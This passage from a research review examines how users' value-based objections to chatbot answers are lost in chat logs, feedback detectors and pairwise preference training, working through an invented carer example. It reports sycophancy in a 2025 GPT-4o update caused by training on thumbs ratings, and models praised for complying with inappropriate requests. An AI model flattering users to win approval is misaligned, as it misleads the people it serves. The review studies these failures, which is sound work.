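Companies keep most of their logs private, so researchers rely heavily on two public collections. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 if they agreed to the publication of their conversations on two separate consent screens. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 22% of the users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China, and 53% of the exchanges were in English.

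In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released another million conversations, held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations came from their free website, where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Nearly half are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model.

The users of WildChat and the LMSYS site don't resemble the general public. WildChat ran on a website popular with machine-learning developers, and people shared the link on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect that many users worked in IT. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site with accounts. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, though WildChat is probably still the best public dataset.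 On the LMSYS site, the most common topics were coding and software. Many visitors came to test the models, and someone testing a model with a made-up question has less reason to take offence at the answer.

A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025 but needs a lot of cleaning. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) kept only 248,000 of about a million deduplicated English conversations from it after removing those with frequently repeated text. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge traffic spikes that did not look like conversation. Neither public collection covers the models people use in late 2026.

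The standard release of WildChat-4.8M also leaves out 1.54 million conversations marked as toxic. Most toxic messages in the original WildChat were sexual, but a user who swears at an offensive answer may set off the same filter. The full release is therefore better for finding value clashes.

A value correction also has to be a follow-up message, and about 59% of WildChat conversations end after a single answer. A researcher can't tell from those conversations whether the user was pleased or offended.

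### Five types of feedback, without the reasons

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted user feedback into five types, a scheme that later log studies have adopted. They took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange and excluded those that were offensive, unsettling or not in English. In the remaining 223, they found 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 conversations. The examples in the table are invented to show what each type might look like if the user were the carer.

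| Type of feedback | Cases | As a value correction | As something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "Plan the week for a daughter who is keeping her mother at home" | "Plan the week hour by hour" |
| Points out a problem and corrects it | 18 | "No, she stays with me. I owe her that" | "No, she's 82, not 72" |
| Points out a problem without correcting it | 13 | "That's wrong", meaning immoral | "That's wrong", meaning untrue |
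| Asks for clarification | 24 | "Is it really a burden to look after your own mother?" | "Is it really that expensive?" |
| Gives positive feedback | 9 | None | "Thank you" |

None of the five types records why the user objected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted labels that coders could assign from the text without complex subjective interpretation. That is reasonable for gathering training data, but it means a moral objection and a complaint about an incorrect date get the same label.

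They also set aside offensive conversations, which probably removed some of the clashes over values. And they dropped an earlier scheme's category for users who carry on despite an error, "Ignore and Continue", because it contains no feedback. A carer who winces at "so you can get your life back" and then asks about costs would therefore count as having given no feedback.

### How often users give feedback

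In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five types to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The table shows how many messages contained feedback at each point. It leaves out one LMSYS conversation with a labelling error.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
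| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These rates are high partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the conversations. The LMSYS conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but there were only 34. The definition of feedback is also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback because it implies the first plot was incomplete.

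Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. Deciding whether a complaint involves values would probably be harder still, because labellers would have to judge the user's reasons.

Refusals explain little of the negative feedback in these logs, although a user may resent a chatbot that treats an honest question as improper. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of the answers they sampled from LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. But an answer can clash with a user's values without being a refusal, as the care-home answer did, and a model can moralise at length while doing what the user asked.

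Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage them to continue. Such praise may show that an answer suited the user's values, but it also rewards behaviour the developer was trying to prevent.

### What automatic detectors miss

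Nobody can read a million conversations, so researchers use a language model to flag messages that contain feedback. They judge how well this works by precision, the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and recall, the share of all feedback messages that the model flags.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, with a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9% on their fully labelled conversations. Suppose it flags 1,000 messages:

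- Real feedback among the flagged messages: 1,000 × 0.611 = 611
- All real feedback in the log: 611 / 0.359 ≈ 1,700
- Real feedback the detector missed: 1,700 − 611 ≈ 1,090

These figures cover feedback of any kind. Value corrections are presumably much rarer, which makes high precision harder to achieve. If 1,000 of 100,000 follow-up messages were value corrections, a detector with the same recall would find 359 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,000, it would add 990 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the messages it flagged would be value corrections.

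Newer models still miss many disagreements. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* used GPT-6.1 Sol to find messages in which users doubted, disputed or rejected an answer. In a check against human labels, 88% of the messages the model flagged counted as negative feedback, but it found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset.

Chat logs don't show all dissatisfaction because users don't always express it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) took 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tried to predict those marks from the text. Their best methods scored about 33% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the follow-up message.

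One method improved from 20% to 33% when it was also given the user's previous message. This seemed to help most with short messages, such as "SHORTER" after a request for an Instagram profile. The previous message could also help with reframing, since "Suppose she lives with us" is informative mainly because the first request did not mention where the mother would live.

Some detectors look at behaviour as well as words. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that treats an abrupt end to a session as strong evidence of dissatisfaction, on a par with a thumbs-down. It treats rephrasing and sudden changes of topic as weaker evidence. Counting abrupt exits could catch some users who leave offended, but people also leave abruptly when they have what they came for.

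### Searching for particular words

Searching for words takes fewer resources, and Erdal's thesis on how users confront ChatGPT about errors is an example. Erdal started with 990,372 WildChat conversations and kept the 97,729 that were in English and had at least six messages, no code and few toxic messages.

The first search matched user messages that began with words such as "no", "but" or "actually", or had a word like "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence. It produced four suitable conversations, and a fifth was found by browsing. Erdal noticed that the model tended to apologise in these conversations and so searched for two apologies in a row. Of the 161 matches, 19 were suitable, bringing the total to 24.

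Those 24 conversations can't be used to estimate how often users object, because Erdal was looking for disputes about factual errors that lasted several turns, and acknowledges that a search by wording inevitably misses some cases. Searching for the model's apologies doesn't depend on the user's wording, but it finds only the corrections that the model apologises for. One user in the thesis, who had been correcting ChatGPT's account of a Canadian court case, eventually typed "rewrite the paragraph and exclude any mention about family involvement", and the model did so without apologising. A search for apologies would miss that correction, and might also miss one from a carer who writes "Rewrite it without the bit about getting my life back".

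A search for value corrections could use phrases such as "my duty", "I believe", "offensive" or "stop lecturing me". It would find "Looking after her is my duty" but miss "That is not how I see it". Researchers can estimate how many corrections the search misses by reading a random sample of the messages that did not match.

Suppose a search of 100,000 follow-up messages returns 500, and coders accept 200 of them as value corrections. They then read 1,000 of the other 99,500 and find two more. Scaled up, that suggests the search missed about 200 cases and caught roughly half. But this estimate is based on only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 missed cases to about 720. Narrowing it would mean reading many thousands of messages.

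Researchers could save some of this work by reading a larger share of the conversations where people ask for advice, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. If they read only those conversations, they would miss clashes in other tasks, such as the literature search on movements against slavery that returned mostly American material.

### Starting with values

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* instead looked for problems in the answers of a career-advice chatbot that a large European employment service launched in early 2024. The chatbot's logs for February and March 2024 contain 16,908 sessions.

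Many of these sessions were trivial or tested the chatbot's limits, so the researchers kept only those in the main local language that had more than one message, no ready-made prompts and no restarts. From the remaining 1,863, they chose 187 in which users disclosed something sensitive, such as a disability, financial trouble or migrant status. Those 187 sessions contained 593 chatbot answers, counting all answers and not just offensive ones.

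Coders checked each answer against nine values and, after discussion, agreed on 585 problems of 32 types. Some could easily offend, such as when the chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, or suggested that an overweight user become a dietitian. Others concerned clarity or consistency, which the study counts as values but which a person may not consider important in life.

The researchers themselves decided what was a problem and did not count how users reacted. The paper does mention a user who wrote "You're not serious, are you?", and criticises the chatbot for missing the dissatisfaction. That message looks like a repair, but without the rest of the conversation, a coder couldn't tell whether it was about values.

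The filtering also removed evidence of workarounds. An offended user may well press the restart button or leave after one answer, and the study excluded both kinds of session. The researchers had good reason to filter, since 90.9% of the messages they kept were genuine questions, but a study of value corrections would need to examine the sessions they discarded.

### Nobody has counted value corrections

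As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted value corrections in chat logs. The closest figures measure something broader or different.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* comes closest. It used WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. In a random sample of 50 challenges, the rate was only 8% to 10%. The positions include claims about facts, such as whether anything ever falls into a black hole. The study also leaves out clashes like the carer's, because her first request stated no position for the model to challenge.

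*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined values in users' opening requests. GPT-4o mini classified only 92 of 10,000 English requests from WildChat as seeking advice. About 23 of those 92 involved a conflict between values, such as a user torn between family duty and a career. These users were describing conflicts in their own lives, and the study did not look at whether they objected to the answers.

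If advice is as rare in other logs, a random sample of a few hundred conversations could easily contain no value corrections like the carer's. A researcher who found none would then learn little about how often such users take offence.

### What never reaches the log

A user can reject an answer in several ways that leave little or no evidence in the log.

**Deleted and regenerated answers.** Backtracking and regenerating were common among the users of companion chatbots Fan and colleagues interviewed. If a platform stores only the final version of a conversation, its logs omit both the offensive remark and the evidence that the user rejected it.

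Chat logs leave out corrections that users make elsewhere. If a user copies a letter into a word processor and deletes a patronising sentence, the log records only that the chatbot wrote the letter and the user asked for nothing more.

**Moves to another conversation or tool.** In Erdal's thesis, the user with the court case gave up on one conversation after two wrong answers. A new conversation began 29 seconds later from the same internet address, with almost the same request. A researcher has to link the two conversations to recognise the workaround. WildChat's scrambled internet addresses, rough locations and browser details can help, but a user's address can change, and many people on one network can share an address. The logs would not show a move to a different company's chatbot.

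Some users may leave without objecting. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* found that people left slightly more often after the assistant challenged them than after it agreed. Users who do complain may not stay long either. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), frustrated messages to ChatGPT were among the strongest signs that a user was about to stop, although the paper's examples are mostly complaints about wrong answers.

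**Later regret.** The carer might thank the model, put her mother in a home and decide months later that she had let the chatbot talk her out of something she believed in. The log would end with her thanks, so it wouldn't record the regret. Such regret may be a particular risk for the people Sharma and colleagues describe who asked Claude for moral verdicts on their lives and often accepted them with little resistance.

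### How silence can make clashes look rare

In an invented example, 1,000 carers ask for help and receive the "get your life back" answer. It offends 200 of them, who respond as follows.

| What the offended users do | Number | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 120 | The conversation ends |
| Move to another chatbot | 30 | The conversation ends |
| Copy the text and edit it elsewhere | 20 | The conversation ends |
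| Regenerate the answer | 10 | A second answer, if the platform keeps a record |
| Reframe without giving a reason | 12 | An ordinary request |
| Object and say why | 8 | A value correction |

Of the 800 carers who were not offended, 480 leave and 320 send another message. With the 20 messages from offended carers, the log contains 340 follow-up messages, and eight of them, or 2.4%, are value corrections. A detector with a recall of 35.9% would find about three of the eight. The answer offended one carer in five, but a researcher who relied on the detector would report value corrections in less than 1% of follow-up messages.

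The log can also be misleading about change over time. Suppose users learn that objecting achieves nothing, and next year only four of the 200 object. The number of value corrections halves, which looks like progress, but the model offends as many people as before.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. If the answer offends 100 people in each of two communities, but ten people object in the first and only two in the second, the first community will seem five times as easily offended. A developer who used the log to set priorities would neglect the people who leave without complaining.

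### Data that could fill the gaps

| Gap in the log | Data that would help | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or regenerated answers | The platform's edit history, with every version | The user's reason |
| Edits made elsewhere | The final text, to compare with the answer | The reason, and texts the user won't share |
| Moves to another tool | A diary covering every tool the user tries | Moves the user forgets to record |
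| Silent exits | A short survey when the user leaves | People who don't respond |
| Later regret | A second survey weeks or months later | Regrets the user doesn't connect with the chatbot |

Edit histories would show that a user had removed the phrase "so you can get your life back", but not whether she found it offensive or merely wordy. Researchers can use diaries and surveys to ask users for their reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chatbots, collected 170 written descriptions of frustrations. Some were about censorship, mainly by ChatGPT and Claude, and others were about sycophancy. These complaints are easier to connect with values than a thumbs-down is, but the survey did not link them to conversations, so nobody can check what the chatbot had said.

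In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation with a note on what they wanted, how it went and how satisfied they were. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet in 23.1% of the conversations they had not achieved what they wanted. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one.

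Most of these failures were probably not value clashes, but adding one question could help identify those that were: "Did anything in the answer conflict with something important to you?" The same question would work in an exit survey. In the invented example, 650 carers left without sending another message, and 170 of them were offended. If 100 of the 650 were chosen at random and all answered the question, about 26 would say yes. Scaling that up to all 650 gives an estimate of 169 offended users, close to the true 170.

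The estimate depends heavily on who answers. If offended users were half as likely to respond as the others, about 15% of responses would be "yes" and the estimate would fall to 98, which is still far better than the log's count of eight. Researchers could check for this by paying a small random group to respond and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

These methods also require more of users than logging does. Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations. This protected the students but may have excluded many of the exchanges in which values matter most. A carer might let researchers read her request for a weekly plan but not want them to know what she deleted from it.

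## What ratings and pairwise choices keep of a value correction

Ratings and pairwise choices show a developer which answers people liked, but rarely why. When a value correction becomes ordinary preference data, it can lose the user's reason, any link to the person who objected, whatever she wrote later, and the answer she wanted if no model offered it. Some newer datasets record some of this information. Nearly all the evidence concerns ratings and disagreements in general, not value corrections.

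### From an objection to a row of data

Suppose the carer tells the chatbot that looking after her mother is her duty. The chatbot shows her two new answers side by side, and she clicks on the one with a weekly plan for home care. The developer now has a record of the prompt, the answer she chose and the one she rejected. This is the usual format, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The prompt can contain the whole conversation so far, and the record then includes her reason in her own words.

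If the developer instead collects choices between answers to her opening request, those choices don't record the reason, since a rater might pick the home-care plan only for its clear timetable. A thumbs-down on the care-home answer is even vaguer, because it doesn't show what the user would have preferred.

Developers also tend to pool the choices of many people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but does not show who made each one. Researchers therefore can't check whether the people who picked home care also put family first in other comparisons, which would suggest that a value was behind the choice.

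A rating covers only what the user has seen when she clicks. If the carer gives a thumbs-up to the home-care plan and the chatbot suggests a care home again three answers later, her second objection comes too late to affect the rating.

The answer a user wants may be missing from the pair she is asked to choose between. If both new answers recommend care homes, the carer can only pick the one that offends her less, and her choice will be recorded as a preference for a care-home answer.

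Zhang and colleagues found that this is likely to happen often. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests, some of which expressed opposing values. Preferences varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

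The researchers also had each model write four answers to the same request, which is usually the most a rater sees. On average, only 15% of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief, and only 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. GPT-4o classified the answers, and was 80% to 91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled themselves. "So you can get your life back" fits the models' usual leaning well, but a carer who thinks in terms of family duty might find that none of the four answers reflects her view.

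### How choices become scores

Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The chance of picking A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 88% when A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

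Suppose many raters compare two answers to the carer's opening request. Answer A recommends a care home and answer B plans a week at home. Seventy per cent of the raters favour A, the rest favour B, and each rater picks their favourite 90% of the time.

- Choices of A by raters who favour A: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63
- Choices of A by raters who favour B: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03
- All choices of A: 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66
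- Learned reward gap: ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66

The last two figures match only by coincidence. If the developer had trained a separate reward model on each group, the gap would have been about 2.2 for both, in favour of A for one group and B for the other. The pooled gap of 0.66 represents a mild preference for care homes, which nobody in the example has.

The next stage of training can make the chatbot follow this mild preference almost every time. Halpern and colleagues explain that it normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In the ideal mathematical case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × gap), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The table assumes that the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training.

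| β | Share of users who get A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

With no penalty, everyone gets A, so every user who sees care as a duty would receive the same unwelcome answer and have to make the same correction.

The correction may still work, because once the carer has typed "Looking after her is my duty", raters see it as part of the prompt and might nearly all choose home care. Training on pooled choices can therefore teach a chatbot to respect a value correction, but users would still need to make the correction as much as before.

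Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several raters' choices on the same pair and keep only the majority choice, which discards the disagreement even earlier. With five raters per pair, A would win the majority vote about 78% of the time in this example, and the learned gap would rise from 0.66 to about 1.27.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the general problem, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. It could be a rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week. The carer's sense of duty is hidden context if she only clicks, but not if she has typed it in the conversation and the developer includes that text in the input.

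They proved that Bradley-Terry training combines choices made under different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers:

BC(a) = (1 / number of answers) × the sum, over every answer b, of P(a over b)

The learned reward ranks one answer above another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

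The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. In the paper's invented example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. That saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college.

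The care-home example can have the same problem. Perhaps the raters who favour A would hardly mind B, while those who favour B find A insulting. If everyone still picks their favourite 90% of the time, the data won't show this difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer has the highest average value to people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise predicts that pooled training will average out rare but important preferences.

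Pooling does less harm when raters differ only through random error. If the errors follow the same pattern for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by their average value to people. This condition fails when values clash, because some answers divide people much more than others.

There is also an argument for giving strong feelings less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones. A reply that sets out both home care and care homes might do well under this rule and offend few users, though critics say the Borda count rewards blandness.

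As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores, which was wider where hidden context seemed to matter. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop indicated that the combined data mixed different standards, although nobody had labelled which standard each choice followed.

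The range can also make training more cautious. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Another version of the method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13%, though accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The method might flag the care-home answer to the carer's request as divisive, but it would not identify who objected or why.

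### What it takes to see a split

According to later work by Halpern and colleagues, developers cannot tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views if they collect only one comparison per person. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about how people choose.

In the care-home example, suppose each rater makes two comparisons of this kind. If 70% favour A and 30% favour B, about 57% of raters will pick A both times, 25% will pick B both times and 18% will pick one of each. If instead every rater has the same 66% chance of picking A, 45% will pick one of each. A gets 66% of all choices in both cases, so the developer can tell them apart only by recording which choices came from the same person.

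*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater and people have to rank at least three answers. The two results make different assumptions, but under both, a single click per person is not enough.

A different voting rule would not necessarily help the carer. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to give answers that win head-to-head comparisons, without using reward scores. In the example, it would still give everyone A, because A wins the only comparison.

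*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. But if 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, a chatbot that gave out the answers at random in those proportions would give only 58% of users their favourite (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone got A. Most carers who wanted B would still get A, and many people who wanted A would get B. To do better, the chatbot needs some sign of which answer each user wants.

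### When users approve of losing their own judgement

Ratings can also favour answers that users perhaps should have questioned. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three risks: that users might come to believe something false, hand their moral judgements over to Claude, or let Claude make decisions that depended on their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each risk. Each risk was rated severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risks.

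They then examined 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three risks, that share was higher among interactions where the risk was moderate or severe.

Approval was well below average, however, when a conversation contained signs that users had already adopted a judgement or taken an action that went against their own values. These signs often included regret. One pattern in the main sample was that users sent messages Claude had drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it was false. A thumbs rating can therefore record a clash with a user's values only if the user notices the clash before rating.

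Users rarely pushed back on Claude's moral verdicts in the 7,883 conversations from the main sample with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements. Nearly all of them actively sought verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?". Pushback was rare partly because of how Sharma and colleagues selected the conversations. Their screening instructions listed pushback among the signs of healthy use that could justify excluding a conversation, and their rating scale defined higher risk partly by how much the user relied on Claude's judgement. They also estimated users' behaviour from summaries of groups of conversations. These users had largely handed over a judgement, so the result can't show how often users in general object to moral advice.

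### A test of a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would encourage such answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended at a point where the chatbot could take over the user's judgement, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 classified them.

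Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model picked the best answer from sets of increasing size. If it favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, their share of the picks should have risen as the sets grew. The share hardly changed, so this reward model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

The reward model did score directive answers higher in some cases. In one, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". An answer that told the user what to do scored 0.838, while one that gave much the same advice but asked what sounded more doable scored −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they predict that about 73% of raters would choose the first answer.

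Those raters might be right, since the user had asked for a decision. Sharma and colleagues say their findings may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences but could also reflect a robust human desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

Their evidence also has gaps. The people who clicked thumbs up or down were self-selected, they were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. When Opus 4.5 classified the answers in the reward-model test, it sometimes gave different labels to answers with the same advice because one of them added a phrase such as "you know best". A phrase like that might please a reader without giving the user any more say.

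### How thumbs ratings contributed to a sycophantic model

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users helped make an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In an update that also included changes to memory and newer data, OpenAI added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward during training. It considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it found that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

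More feedback from users before the release didn't reveal the problem. The small number of users to whom OpenAI gave the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its pre-launch checks and went ahead because of the users' positive response. On 27 April it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

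A thumbs-down from the carer looks the same as one from a user who disliked hearing the truth. Training that tries to avoid both will tend to produce a more agreeable chatbot. That chatbot might well switch to home care at once and earn the carer's thumbs-up, even if it dropped its warning about leaving her mother alone at night.

OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with regrets like those in the Claude conversations, provided OpenAI asks users again after they have had time to reflect.

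### Recording who chose and why

Some datasets record much more about the person making each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries first completed a survey about themselves, which asked them to describe in their own words their values and other things important to them. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, some about anything they liked, some about something important to them and some about controversial topics.

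In PRISM, up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100 on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM therefore records how strongly people felt as well as which answer they liked best. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated the importance of several possible reasons for their choice. They also wrote an average of about 29 words on the conversation as a whole, including what was missing and what their ideal conversation would have been.

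If the carer had taken part in PRISM, the dataset might contain her belief in family duty, her low score for the care-home answer, her objection in the next message and a description of the plan she wanted. That is far more than a click would preserve. But her written comment would cover the whole conversation, so a researcher might struggle to connect it to the phrase "get your life back".

Her survey answers would not reliably fill that gap. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what participants said in the survey mattered to them and the reasons they later gave for their choices. People with different beliefs also asked the same things. In one group of nearly identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Across such groups, people's preferences differed even though they asked the same questions.

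PRISM also shows how many people a single choice of model leaves out. When the most successful model for the American sample appeared with three others picked at random, participants chose it only 45% of the time. The dataset is limited for studying a case like the carer's because participants were English-speaking online workers and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which is very short for a care plan.

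Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries as their survey. Of these, 66% are comparisons in languages other than English. Each person typically made 67 comparisons, enough to check whether someone who favours family care once does so again. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on those prompts directly.

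Participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One praised an answer for recognising that each child develops at their own pace, which comes close to stating a value. These explanations are easier to use than PRISM's comments because each is tied to a particular choice. Participants also wrote their own follow-up messages in conversations of two to four turns, so they could object there too.

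Community Alignment also addresses the problem that people can't choose an answer they weren't shown. For each opening prompt, a model wrote three deliberately different answers, and the researchers added a standard one. In their tests, asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that put security first from 30% to 53%. Many sets would still lack the answer that someone like the carer wanted.

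The variety made a large difference to training. Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM to try to teach models to favour particular values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers beat the original at expressing the chosen value only slightly more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied sets beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiments show that models can learn such values when the right answers are among the options, but they did not test whether real users were happier.

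### Modelling groups separately

A developer that knows which choices came from the same person can train for different types of user. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a developer limited to one model for everyone does best by maximising the average reward across types. Doing so requires some information about the raters, though even a little helps.

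In the care-home example, the average gap is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2, or about 0.88 in favour of A, so the single model would still recommend a care home. Other methods allow for several groups. For instance, Expectation-Maximization DPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions, models the raters as a mixture of types. A chatbot trained this way could give A to one group and B to the other.

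The chatbot would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to. A request like "Help me plan care for my mother" reveals little about this, and guessing from someone's age, religion or country could offend them again. The best evidence is often the user's correction. Once the carer has said she sees care as a duty, a chatbot that remembers this could start from it next time. But OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, so the chatbot should remember what she values without assuming she always wants agreement.

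The table compares how much of the carer's correction each approach could recover.

| Approach | Her reason | Who objected | What she wrote later | An answer nobody offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairwise choice | Only if it is in the prompt | Usually not | No | No |
| Thumbs rating | Only if she typed it before rating | Not from the rating alone | No | No |
| PRISM | Ratings of possible reasons and a comment on the whole conversation | Yes, with her values in her own words | Yes, until the conversation ends | A description, if she writes one |
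| Community Alignment | An explanation for 44% of choices | Yes, with all her other choices | Yes, for two to four turns | More likely to be on offer |
| A range of scores for each answer | No | No, only that raters disagree | No | No |
| Separate models for groups | No | Her likely group | No | No |

Even a good explanation affects training only if the developer uses a method that takes it into account. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so a reward model trained on Community Alignment in the standard way would not use what people wrote about their choices.

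## How models are trained on users' follow-up messages

Some training methods use the follow-up message itself, not only ratings and choices. The simplest methods record only whether the user was pleased. Others use the complaint to write a better answer, or measure how the message changes the model's choice of words. The experiments cover all kinds of feedback without separating value corrections from other complaints, so the effects on the carer's messages below are inferred from how each method works.

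### Keeping only praise or complaint

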